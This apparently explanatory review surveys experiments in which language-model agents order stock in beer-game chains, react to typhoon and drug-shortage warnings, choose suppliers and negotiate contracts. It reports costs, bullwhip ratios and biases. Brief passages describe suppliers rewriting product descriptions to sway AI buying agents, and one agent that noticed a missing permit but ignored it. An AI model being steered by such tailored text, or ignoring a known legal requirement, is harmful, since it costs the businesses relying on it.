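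Amar's reruns show that the exact ratios are unreliable. In one game with GPT-6 Luna, the factory's ratio was 6.9 the first time and 113.4 the second, with identical customers and instructions. In another, the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 to 134.2. Only two findings held in both rounds: DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna amplified more than the pass-through rule at every position, and DeepSeek also amplified more than the order-up-to rule. Amar did not rerun GLM. With three games per condition and 12 periods per game, finer rankings between models are mostly noise.

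Some of the apparent swings in the first round came from technical failures rather than decisions. Of DeepSeek's 288 requests, 22 failed because its answer hit a length limit, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. Even with a limit three times as long, DeepSeek sometimes used all of it on hidden reasoning and never gave a number. If a company's purchasing system treats a missing answer as "buy nothing", a technical fault becomes a sudden drop in demand for the supplier, followed by a catch-up order. Defaulting to the usual weekly quantity would do less harm.

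### Do agents count what is on order?

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with language models. They report the results in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* and, at greater length, in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. Demand was again uniformly distributed between zero and eight. They used two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two with stronger reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, and ran each set-up 32 times, with 20 weeks per run.

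The researchers then estimated how much each agent cut its next order for every case on the shelf and for every case already on the way. The two effects should be equal, but in every set-up, with weak and strong models alike, a case on the way had less effect. The agents thus made the best-known error of human players. Better reasoning did not remove it, although teams of stronger models had lower costs.

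Trained policies made the same error. Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds, both rewarded for each company's own profit, and both amplified demand and undercounted the supply line. A simple formula that tracked recent sales and subtracted goods on order did neither to a statistically significant degree. Theory suggests that such a formula would amplify demand somewhat, so the test may have been too small to detect the effect. Even so, the results favour the formula for a company concerned only with order swings.

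The study also allows a comparison with human teams. At two American universities, their average order variance was 8,434 and 1,148, compared with 29 to 58 for the language models. The medians were much closer, at 20 and 31 for people and 12 to 23 for the models, so a typical team of agents is only moderately steadier than a typical team of people. The averages differ so much because the orders of an occasional human team ran completely out of control, which did not happen with the agents.

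*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found the same difference across nine published experiments in operations management, including Croson and Donohue's. Language models usually reproduced the direction of human errors but not their spread or extremes. A company that used language models to simulate its own buyers would therefore underestimate both how badly those buyers can go wrong and the benefit of replacing them.

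### One better agent in a chain of weaker ones

Companies will not all adopt the same agent at once, so Jiang and colleagues also placed one stronger model among three weaker ones. When the stronger model acted as wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs, but the chain's total cost was higher than with four weaker models. A company that bought the stronger model for one of these positions would have been pleased with it and unable to see the harm to its partners. The stronger model helped the chain somewhat only as the retailer, which sees customer demand directly.

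Jiang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model responds more sharply to orders that its neighbours have already distorted. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the higher cost than for this explanation.

The problem disappeared when all four agents could see one another's stock and backlog. Sharing this information reduced order variance in every combination of models, and chains with four stronger models and full information had the lowest costs. However, agents with shared data were also told to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told only about their own position and costs. The improvement may be partly due to this broader objective, and a fair test would vary the information and the instructions separately.

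That could help explain why Long and colleagues found so little benefit in sharing stock figures. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from sharing information with five older models, all of which amplified orders. It divides the standard deviation of one company's orders by that of the next company towards the customer, so its figures are not comparable with ordinary bullwhip ratios. Shared information lowered this measure for Qwen-2.5 from 13.78 to 4.45 at one point in the chain and from 23.07 to 10.73 at another. GPT-4o copied its partners' orders, which brought the measure close to zero and made its orders look steady, although it had stopped responding to its own situation.

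Not every company in a chain may need to share its data. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues let only two neighbouring companies share their figures, and the chain gained about as much as when all four did. They also replaced two agents in a chain of Llama 3.1 models with stronger ones that could see each other's stock, and the chain became about as steady as one made up entirely of Qwen models. In the earlier experiment, adding one good agent without shared information made matters worse, but the two results are hard to compare because the studies used different models and the later one gives few figures. Negotiation may work as well as sharing data. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect.

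### What a line of four companies leaves out

Every company in these games has one customer, whereas a real distributor may serve a hundred shops. The agent bullwhip would be much weaker if those shops made independent mistakes, but not if they all used a model that erred in the same direction. Researchers can't compare these cases in a game with one customer per company, although the difference could matter more than any of the ratios measured so far.

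Each company in the beer game also has only one customer, so customers don't compete for scarce goods and have no reason to inflate their orders during a shortage. The factory never has to hire or dismiss workers, and no company goes bankrupt, however long its backlog. Swings in orders therefore appear only as the cost of stock and late deliveries. The game's score doesn't measure fragility, such as whether those swings would leave a real supplier unable to cope with the next shock.

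Using one product and fixed delivery times simplifies the task further. *AIM-Bench* includes separate tests with a single company, and models that did well in one test often did badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the best of the five at the newsvendor problem but had the largest swings in the beer game. GPT-4o's costs were among the lowest in the beer game but the highest when delivery times varied, more than three times those of GPT-4.1. Beer game scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing an agent for a company whose suppliers are sometimes late.

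In most of these experiments, the agent's orders went straight to the supplier, with nobody to hold an order for 100 cases when customers wanted eight. Human review would reduce the agent bullwhip more if the damage comes from a few absurd orders than if it comes from many plausible ones. The spending cap's effect on the worst runs suggests that the absurd orders matter more, but the cap did not remove all the variation, and a reviewer would not think to stop an order for 14 cases instead of 10.

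## Experiments with warnings and shortages

In most of the games described so far, deliveries could be late but always arrived. A closed port or a shortage alert tests a different skill, because the buyer has to decide how much to buy in preparation for a supply failure that may never happen.

### A port that may close

In November 2026, Joo, Cheon and Lee reported such a test in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. Their version of the beer game has an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. A game lasts 40 rounds of one day each. Consumers want between zero and eight units a day, four on average, and most orders take four days to arrive. Costs are the usual 0.5 a day for a unit in stock and 1.0 for a unit of backlog. Separate copies of one language model ran the four companies, and the researchers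 told each copy to minimise the total cost across all four. They did not name the beer game in the instructions, so that the models would be less likely to recall it.

On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for about three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close. If it closes, no cargo passes through on days 17 to 19. After that the port can release five units a day, so the 12 units that have piled up take another 12 days to clear. The port closes in half of all cases, and the updates are accurate in that the port closes after 70% of those that put the chance at 70%.

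The first warning leaves the importer only two days to act. An order placed on day 12 arrives on day 16, before the port closes, but one placed on day 13 arrives after it has closed.

### How much extra stock is worth ordering

To judge the agents' reactions, Joo and colleagues needed a sensible reaction to compare them with. They used an order-up-to rule with a fixed target and added a buffer to the target while the warning was in force:

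buffer = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand

The formula sets the buffer equal to the supply the importer can expect to lose. At 50% this gives 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units, and at 70% it gives 8.4. Joo and colleagues then tried smaller and larger multiples of this buffer in 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand.

When only the importer added a buffer, half the formula's amount worked best, lowering the chain's expected cost by 6.3, or about 1%. The full buffer made almost no difference, and four times the full buffer raised the cost by 110.9. The full buffer helped so little partly because the factory cannot fill the extra orders at once. In runs where the warning rose to 70% and the port did close, the buffer cut backlog costs at the other three companies by 41.9. But it added 16.0 in storage costs at those companies and 13.4 in costs at the factory, for a net saving of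 12.5.

When all four companies added the full buffer, the expected cost rose by 62.8, and no buffer size lowered it. Timing explains much of this. If the wholesaler orders six extra units on day 11, the order reaches the importer on day 13, one day too late for the importer to replace those units before the port closes. The extra order therefore depletes the importer's stock just before its deliveries stop. In runs with a 70% warning and a closure, the retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit late for one day), while the importer's rose from 108 to 147.

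The extra orders also add up along the chain. If the retailer, the wholesaler and the importer each want six more units and each passes on the orders it receives, the importer eventually orders 18 extra units to cover an expected loss of six. This resembles the earlier rationing example, in which buyers inflated their orders for scarce goods, except that here a forecast is enough to prompt the extra orders.

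### Four chains of agents

Joo and colleagues ran chains of four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on ten of the demand sequences. They ran each chain with and without the warnings and compared the costs. The extra orders in the table are those the whole chain placed on days 11 to 15 when the update raised the chance of closure to 70%.

| Who placed the orders | Cost with no warning and an open port | Extra units ordered | Change in expected cost caused by the warning |
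|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, half buffer at importer | 593 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
| Order-up-to rule, full buffer at importer | 593 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The warning raised the average cost of every chain of agents. For Opus and Sonnet, costs rose on all ten demand sequences. If the warning made no difference, the chance of ten results in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024, so these two increases are statistically significant. Terra's cost rose on only five sequences and Sol's on seven, which could easily be due to chance. Sol did significantly worse than the rule with half the buffer, but Terra did not.

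The Opus and Sonnet chains lost more by reacting to the warning than a well-run chain with no warning would have lost to the typhoon itself. Even in runs where the port closed, none of the four chains gained from the warning on average. False alarms accounted for 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's, but less than half of the loss at Opus and Sonnet. A company that tested its agents only on real closures, or only on false alarms, could therefore miss most of the harm.

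### Where the losses came from

Agents at all four companies stocked up, although their instructions showed where the port was. During the warning, the Opus retailer and wholesaler ordered 5.8 and 9.9 extra units, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 at Terra. The Sonnet retailer justified one order by the need "to build a small buffer". Sonnet's 33 extra units, spread over five days and four companies, averaged fewer than two per order, and a manager reviewing an order for six units instead of four would have seen no reason to stop it. A spending cap like the one Long and colleagues tested would hardly have mattered either, because it would have allowed each company about 320 units over the 40 days, and the Opus importer ordered only 15.5 extra units during the warning.

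Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus but lost almost three times as much. Joo and colleagues checked whether the size of the reaction could explain this by adding buffers to the order-up-to rule so that it placed as many extra orders as each model. When it matched Sonnet's extra orders, the rule lost between 23 and 37, far less than Sonnet's 169.

Timing was part of the difference. Terra placed 51% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when goods could still get through the port, compared with 27% for Sonnet. From day 16 to day 19, the other three chains ordered less than they had in the same closure without a warning, while Sonnet ordered 30.8 units more. Its wholesaler kept drawing stock from an importer that could not replace it. In runs with a 70% warning and a closure, the importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days, which accounts for most of Sonnet's loss in those runs.

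Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods already on the way. In Joo and colleagues' estimates, Terra, Sol and Opus gave a unit on the way 47% to 90% of the weight of a unit in stock, compared with 34% for the people in Sterman's experiment. The Sonnet importer gave it 27% and the Sonnet wholesaler 13%, while Sonnet's retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were on the way. An agent that doesn't count the extra goods it has already ordered as a precaution will order them again. With only four models, though, the link between underweighting these goods and the size of the loss could be a coincidence. Joo and colleagues suggest testing it directly by showing each agent its inventory position and seeing whether the losses shrink.

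Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the problem. In normal weather, all four chains had average bullwhip ratios below one at every company, meaning the agents ordered more steadily than consumers bought. With a 70% warning and a closure, Sonnet's ratio rose to 1.47 at the importer and 1.43 at the factory. The other three chains' ratios stayed below one even as the warning raised their costs, because orders can be steady and still too large.

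### A lean chain and a well-stocked one

Joo and colleagues also measured the cost of an unannounced closure. They compared the order-up-to rule, under which most companies keep about one day's demand as safety stock, with a rule that imitates people by using Sterman's formula and his players' average settings. Companies hold much more stock under the second rule.

| Ordering rule | Port stays open | Port closes | Increase |
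|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to (lean) | 593.8 | 709.3 | 19.4% |
| Human-like (well stocked) | 1,336.2 | 1,370.1 | 2.5% |

The lean chain is more fragile than the well-stocked one because the same port closure raises its cost by a far larger percentage. But even with the port closed, it costs only about half as much as the well-stocked chain does with the port open. A closure would have to do roughly nine times as much damage to both chains before their total costs were equal. That could happen at a plant where one missing part stops production, but this game is far from that case because a late unit costs only 1.0 a day.

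The comparison makes protection look more expensive than it needs to be. Most of the human-like chain's high cost comes from its own order swings, which reach a bullwhip ratio of 3.76 at the factory. A company could probably hold as much extra stock for less if it ordered more steadily.

The agents fit the same pattern. Without a warning, a closure added only 15 to the cost of the Opus chain and 14 to Sonnet's, compared with 55 for the lean rule on the same demand sequences. But the Opus chain cost 852 even with the port open, more than the roughly 649 that the lean chain cost with it closed. Opus and Sonnet held too much stock, which is the opposite of the common worry that cost-minimising agents will cut stock until any interruption causes a shortage.

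The agents did so even though Joo and colleagues had told them to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Theory blames much of the fragility of supply chains on companies that ignore the costs they impose on others, but these agents had been told to count those costs. They did harm because they misjudged how to reach a sensible goal. The experiment shows that a company cannot make its agents react well merely by giving them a broader objective. Selfish objectives may still be harmful, but the experiment had no agents with selfish instructions for comparison.

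### How far the typhoon results carry

All four models ran with their reasoning effort set to low. Opus averaged 146 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per reply, about a short paragraph, and Terra averaged 51, about a couple of sentences. More reasoning might have corrected the neglect of the supply line, although Jiang and colleagues found the same neglect in stronger reasoning models. Low effort is still a plausible setting, since a company that reorders thousands of parts every day might well choose it to save money.

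Ten demand sequences are enough to establish large losses like those of Opus and Sonnet, but not small gains. On those ten, the best rule saved 7.8, with a margin of error from a loss of 6.9 to a gain of 26.6. Joo and colleagues needed the full 1,000 sequences to confirm that the rule saves anything. They also asked the models for each decision only once, so some of the variation between sequences may come from the models' inconsistency. All the agents received identically worded instructions, and Long and colleagues found that a small change of wording could shift costs considerably.

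The invented typhoon has realistic odds. Joo and colleagues matched satellite records of ship arrivals at 136 ports with storm tracks from 2019 to 2025 and found a sharp fall in arrivals in 46% of the 1,501 cases in which a storm came within 400 km of a port. The supply chain is less realistic. Its goods cross the sea in two days, whereas a real ocean crossing can take weeks. In that case, no order placed after a seven-day warning would arrive before the closure, and companies could prepare only by competing for stock already in the country. The simulated port also handles nobody else's cargo. If a hundred importers reacted as Opus did, their extra orders would all join the same queue when the port reopened.

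*CyPortQA* (Kuai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a test with real storms, found the opposite error. It gave seven older models the official forecasts for storms that approached American ports between 2015 and 2023, and asked which Coast Guard alert level each port should be on. GPT-4o chose the right level 35% of the time, too low a level 37% and too high a level 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose too low a level in 58% of cases and too high a level in 22%.

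Joo and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference. A model that sets an alert level answers once, while an ordering agent decides every day and can add a little more each time. But the models also differ, and nobody has tested the same models on both tasks. For now, a company cannot use how cautiously an agent reads a forecast to predict how much it will order.

### How people react when supply stops

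No people played the typhoon game, so it cannot show whether agents react worse than human buyers would. The human-like rule is no substitute for human players, because Joo and colleagues gave it the same buffer formula as the order-up-to rule. The closest comparisons come from beer games in which supply failed without warning.

In one of these, at Lehigh University, every player knew that customers would always want 50 units per period. The factory could normally make 60, but its capacity fell at random times to about 40. All players could see when it had fallen, but only the factory player could find out by how much. Of the 54 retailers, wholesalers and distributors whose games were included in the analysis, 39 ordered less during these periods, although most individual changes were too small to be statistically significant. Ordering less makes sense in a game that scores the whole team,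 because a factory at full capacity cannot ship more and every unfilled order adds to its backlog.

The shortage also seems to have made players pay attention to goods on order. Thirteen of the 36 wholesalers and distributors gave these goods more weight than goods in stock, which is very rare in ordinary beer games. Some retailers changed their orders so sharply that orders swung most in the middle of the chain rather than at the factory. People can therefore over-react to a disruption as well, but in this game they mostly did so by cutting their orders.

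The agents' behaviour during the port closure was more mixed. The Sol and Opus importers also cut their orders, by about half a unit a day, while the Sonnet importer raised its orders by 2.2 units a day, although goods ordered during the closure could not arrive until the port reopened.

Sarkar and Kumar (2015), in *A behavioral experiment on inventory management with supply chain disruption*, tested whether news of a stoppage helps. They halted either the factory or the retailer for five periods and told some teams as soon as the stoppage began. When the factory stopped, the informed teams ordered more steadily and had lower costs, and the companies nearest the factory gained most. When the retailer stopped, the informed teams did not benefit significantly.

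So information about a disruption lowered costs for people and raised them for agents, but the two groups received different kinds of information. Sarkar and Kumar's players learned of a stoppage that was certain and already under way, while the agents had to weigh the probability of an event that happened only half the time. Shoppers who clear the shelves before a storm suggest that people might handle such a warning just as badly, but finding out would require giving human teams the same typhoon warnings.

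### Early alerts about drug shortages

A warning can also lead manufacturers to make more, in which case extra purchases by buyers need not leave anyone short. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with language models acting as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), several competing drug manufacturers and one buyer representing a group of hospitals.

Each round represents three months. A manufacturer may lose part of its capacity, and the others make up the difference as far as they can. The FDA agent learns which manufacturers have reported problems and the size of the total shortage, then decides whether to publish an alert. The other manufacturers then decide whether to pay for new capacity, which becomes available a round later, and the hospital buyer decides how much to order. No manufacturer can see its competitors' capacity, and the buyer can see only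 how much it has received in total.

Cui and colleagues compared a policy where the FDA agent issues alerts only after confirming a shortage with one where it warns of possible shortages at the first signs of trouble. Early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply stayed about the same. Manufacturers held back because they were unsure whether the extra demand would last.

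The buyer's reaction was reasonable for an agent minimising its own expected cost. Holding a spare unit cost 0.1 a round and being a unit short cost 1.1, so under the newsvendor formula it should hold enough stock to cover demand about 92% of the time (1.1/1.2). A better-calibrated agent might also stockpile after a warning. In the typhoon game, by contrast, the agents' extra orders raised the cost they were supposed to lower.

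Three features of the simulation weaken the result, however. Cui and colleagues instructed the buyer to stockpile only after credible signals "such as FDA alerts", so more alerts were almost bound to produce more stockpiling. The simulation also counts a shortage whenever deliveries fall below orders, including orders for the stockpile, so an alert can create a recorded shortage without any patient missing a dose. And because a single buyer represents all the hospitals, the simulation leaves out the most harmful kind of hoarding, in which one hospital's stockpiling leaves another without supplies.

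### Checking the simulation against real shortages

Cui and colleagues compared their simulation with 51 American drug shortages that had ended. A manufacturer had stopped making the drug in 11 of these, and the FDA recorded no specific reason for the other 40. They measured the difference in length between each simulated shortage and the real one. As a baseline, they asked a language model to write the whole course of each shortage in a single reply.

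With GPT-4o, simulated shortages in the first group were on average 4.5% longer than the real ones, while the baseline's were 28.3% shorter. In the second group, of 40, the simulated shortages were 34.8% too short, a larger error than the baseline's 23.1%. The test of early alerts used this second group, where the simulation fits reality least well.

Even the 4.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each simulation ran for as long as the real shortage had lasted, and if the simulated shortage had not ended by then, Cui and colleagues recorded it as lasting one quarter longer than the real one. If the real shortage lasted six quarters and the simulated one never ended, the recorded error would therefore be only 17% (1/6). Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. The check does not test stockpiling, since it compares how long shortages lasted, not how much hospitals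 bought.

The simulation provides some support for issuing alerts later. When Cui and colleagues switched off all announcements in the first group of cases, the average error rose from 4.5% to 19.1%, meaning simulated shortages lasted longer. The buyer kept stockpiling after deliveries fell short, and manufacturers became more reluctant to expand without a public signal they could trust. Alerts may do more good when they confirm a shortage than when they predict one, although the two tests used different sets of cases.

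### Hoarding by a faulty program

Some reports of hoarding by AI agents describe stockpiles that no agent decided to build. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, and found that cooperating AI agents did worse than a fixed order-up-to rule. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer ran out, and the retailer often met less than 5% of customer demand. The rule is a poor benchmark, however, because it met only about 11%.

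Dhar traces the hoarding to the program that carried out the agents' plans. The manufacturer ordered goods for the whole chain, as in vendor-managed inventory, but the program had no step that sent them on to the retailer. In the later tests of responses to a transport disruption, ordinary code also replaced the language model's written answers to make the results repeatable. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that language models tend to hoard. A company that connects a capable agent to its warehouse software could still make the same mistake, and the agent's orders would look sensible while the shops ran out of stock. After Dhar added the missing step and let the AI component set the stock targets in advance, the retailer met all customer demand, even with the transport disruption.

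## Experiments with AI agents that choose suppliers

In the beer game and the typhoon game, each company has one supplier and cannot switch. Other experiments let agents choose their suppliers, so these experiments can test whether agents concentrate their purchases, ignore reliability or go without a backup. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ordering, because two of the main studies concern consumer shopping and only one simulation, of road freight, has many AI buyers competing for the same business suppliers.

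### Suppliers that overstate their quality

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. A model starts with $80,000 and runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. It can choose among 965 offers from 831 suppliers, adapted from Alibaba.com listings. The model is scored on the shop's final net worth, so its objective is closer to profit than to low purchase cost.

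Each offer shows a price, a minimum order, a delivery time and a quality level, but some suppliers overstate their quality or deliver later than they promise. The agent can look up background information on a supplier before ordering, although some problems become apparent only when the goods arrive. It can also name a main supplier and a backup, and replace either one later.

| Model | Mean final net worth | Runs that kept the starting $80,000 (of 10) |
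|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | 1 |
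| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 |

The best strategy that human experts programmed for the same market earned $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. But these scores also reflect pricing, advertising and fines, and Pan and colleagues do not report how often each model investigated a supplier, left one after a bad delivery or kept a backup. The test therefore doesn't show whether the weaker models stayed with the cheapest visible offer.

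In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that it lacked a required permit, but it never applied for one and ran up $80,000 in fines. An agent that similarly noticed bad deliveries but did not act on them would keep buying from the same supplier. The two leading models bought only seven or eight different products, compared with 26 to 52 under the expert strategies, though each product could still have come from a different supplier.

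Pan and colleagues also tested fixed buying programs, and the careless ones made less money. A program that weighed demand, full cost, quality and delivery time finished with $144,069, while one that bought only the cheapest products finished with $80,433. In a separate test, a program that pursued supplier discounts earned $88,462, compared with $105,382 for one with no preferred suppliers. Sensibly favouring familiar suppliers brought no gain, but thirty days is too short to test Deming's case for long relationships.

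The game also includes incidents that affect products, suppliers or routes. Responding to real ones earned about $3,600 more than ignoring them all, while acting on misleading signals cost about $29,000. As in the typhoon game, reacting badly to a warning could be worse than not reacting.

A month also gives an agent little time to learn from a bad delivery, and none to learn about a failure that happens once in thirty years. Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over a long run, but Pan and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that cover a narrower range of business tasks, so its scores would be even weaker evidence about supplier choice.

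### What a price instruction does to reliability

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues provides more direct evidence on reliability, because each of its 50 shippers had a stated priority. In the last week of one run, shippers told to put cost first paid an average unit price of 0.50 and chose hauliers with a 45% chance of earning a good review for a delivery. Shippers told to put reliability first paid an average of 1.48 and chose hauliers with an 88% chance.

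The simulation sets each haulier's starting price and reliability independently, so a shipper that chose only on price would at first get average reliability, about 60%. The cost-first shippers ended up below that, probably because the other shippers had bid up the prices of the reliable hauliers.

However, putting cost first did not make these shippers concentrate their choices on one haulier. In another run, one haulier received 58% to 68% of first choices from the shippers that put reliability, capacity or route expertise first, and none from those that put cost first. These are single runs, but they suggest that instructing shippers to seek reliability can lead them to favour the same haulier.

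Consumer agents also respond to quality signals unless their instructions stress price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models eight Amazon listings at a time, in categories such as staplers and washing machines, and asked them to pick one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts, badges and positions on the page. For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star offset a 67% higher price. The same increase in rating offset a price about a third higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and about a quarter higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

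A badge showing that the platform recommended a product raised the product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and put price first, the models gave price much more weight and the badge much less. A company that gives its procurement agent a similar instruction may also weaken the agent's response to signs of quality. But even a high rating shows only that past buyers liked a product, and buyers would need other evidence that its maker could deliver after a fire.

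### Do different models pick the same seller?

The shopping agents often favoured different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. But the freight agents favoured the same haulier whichever vendor's model they ran on. Buying standard industrial parts is probably more like buying freight than buying watches, so using several vendors' models may do little to spread parts orders across suppliers.

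A product's position on the page also affected the shopping agents' choices. All three models chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised Claude's chance of choosing it about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain data list instead of a web page. In the freight market, however, showing every shipper the hauliers in the same order had no clear effect on concentration.

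A model update can move orders between suppliers overnight. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. If many companies' agents ran on the same model, a valve maker could lose orders from all of them at once without changing its price or quality.

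Suppliers can also win orders by tailoring their product descriptions to the buying model. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, and by as much as 24 points in one case. A supplier could gain business this way without becoming any more reliable.

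### Long lists and quick replies

Agents can compare far more suppliers than a person has time to, but longer lists do not necessarily spread orders more widely. In the freight market, Ezaki and colleagues varied how many of the 20 hauliers each shipper could see. With GPT agents, the three most popular hauliers received 26% to 31% of first choices when shippers saw ten hauliers or fewer, and 43% when they saw all 20. With Gemini agents, the share was 51% when shippers saw all 20. With Claude agents, it stayed between 25% and 31% however many hauliers shippers saw.

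Much of the increase is mechanical, because shippers can all favour the same haulier only if it appears on all their lists. Showing each buyer a different random selection of suppliers would therefore limit crowding, but it could hide the best supplier from some buyers.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also found that longer lists led to worse purchases, in a consumer test. Agents for up to 100 customers searched up to 300 businesses for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. They had instructions to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. In the restaurant test, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it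 can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast reply gave a supplier 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. If one supplier's software always answered first, that supplier could get nearly every order. If all suppliers answered equally fast, chance would determine whose offer arrived first, and orders would be spread among them.

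### How far shopping tests carry over

The studies by Allouah and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues test models from 2025 on consumer shopping, with agents making one-off purchases for individuals. A car maker, by contrast, buys the same valve for years, from suppliers its engineers have approved, under contracts that set delivery dates and penalties. Neither study gives agents a reason to keep a second supplier or includes a supplier failure.

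The percentages for particular brands therefore have almost no bearing on industrial buying. Sensitivity to list order and wording is more likely to carry over to industrial buying, since purchasing software also presents suppliers as lists with descriptions. The preference for first offers should be easy to prevent in a formal tender, where the buyer collects bids until a deadline and compares them all. This preference could matter more when a company urgently needs a replacement part and has no time for a tender.

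*Business Arena* and the freight simulation are closer to industrial buying, but neither measures whether agents choose to keep a backup supplier. The freight agents named three hauliers for each load only because their instructions required it.

### What an agent gives up in a negotiation

An agent told to cut the price could accept slower delivery or weaker penalties in return, which would save money now but make a later failure more costly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI buyers and sellers. However, the contracts covered only quantity and payment, so the agents could not trade away delivery or quality terms.

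In the same study, the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. If the seller loses money, a cost-minimising buyer will record the contract as a success, even though it brings the supplier closer to bankruptcy. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before a weak model can accept a deal.

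The choice of AI vendor also affected suppliers' margins. When Alibaba's strongest Qwen model sold to top models from other vendors, it kept only 27% of the joint gain from the deal. In Elliott and colleagues' network model, lower profits give companies less reason to invest in reliable supply, so agents that consistently push down suppliers' margins could make a network more fragile even if no supplier sells at a loss.

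### One need, several agreements

Software can negotiate with many suppliers at once, and several may agree before the buyer can call off the rest. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer that needs one unit by a deadline. It contacts *m* sellers with the same maximum price, and each accepts independently with probability *q*. The results for the buyer are:

chance of at least one agreement = 1 − (1 − q)^m

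expected surplus agreements = mq − [1 − (1 − q)^m]

With ten sellers that each have a 30% chance of accepting, the buyer finds a supplier 97% of the time, but it ends up with three agreements on average when it needs only one. At least two sellers accept in 85% of cases.

Each extra negotiation is useful only if all the others fail, so its value shrinks as *m* grows. Suppose a deal is worth $1,000 more to the buyer than no deal, each negotiation costs $1 and cancelling is free. By Xu and Zhu's formula, the buyer should contact 16 sellers, which produces 4.8 agreements on average. If cancelling each surplus agreement costs $100, the buyer should contact only seven sellers, which produces 2.1 agreements on average. Xu and Zhu also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a buyer that contacts more sellers should offer each a lower maximum price, which gives a price-minimising agent another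 reason to negotiate with many sellers.

Their model treats a surplus agreement only as a cost and leaves out what the sellers do next. Suppose the buyer needs a single batch of 1,000 valves. The 16 valve makers receive enquiries for 16,000 in total, and about five agree to supply 1,000 each. Those that buy metal or schedule overtime before the cancellation arrives have responded to demand that never existed. Lee and colleagues described the same problem with duplicate orders for memory chips, but those buyers feared a shortage, whereas this buyer duplicates its enquiries in ordinary times to get a better price.

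A real shortage would make enquiries a worse signal of demand. If the chance of acceptance at the same maximum price fell from 30% to 10%, and cancelling were still free, the buyer's best number of sellers to contact would rise from 16 to 44, although it still needed only one batch. A supplier that used enquiries to forecast demand would predict a sharp rise just as capacity ran short. Cancellation fees would reduce the duplication, and so would telling suppliers that an enquiry is one of many.

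### If the favourite failed

None of these studies both measures how heavily many AI buyers concentrate on one supplier and then disrupts that supplier. Ezaki and colleagues measure the concentration but do not test a disruption. They note that if hauliers could leave the market, crowding might lead to failed deliveries rather than higher prices.

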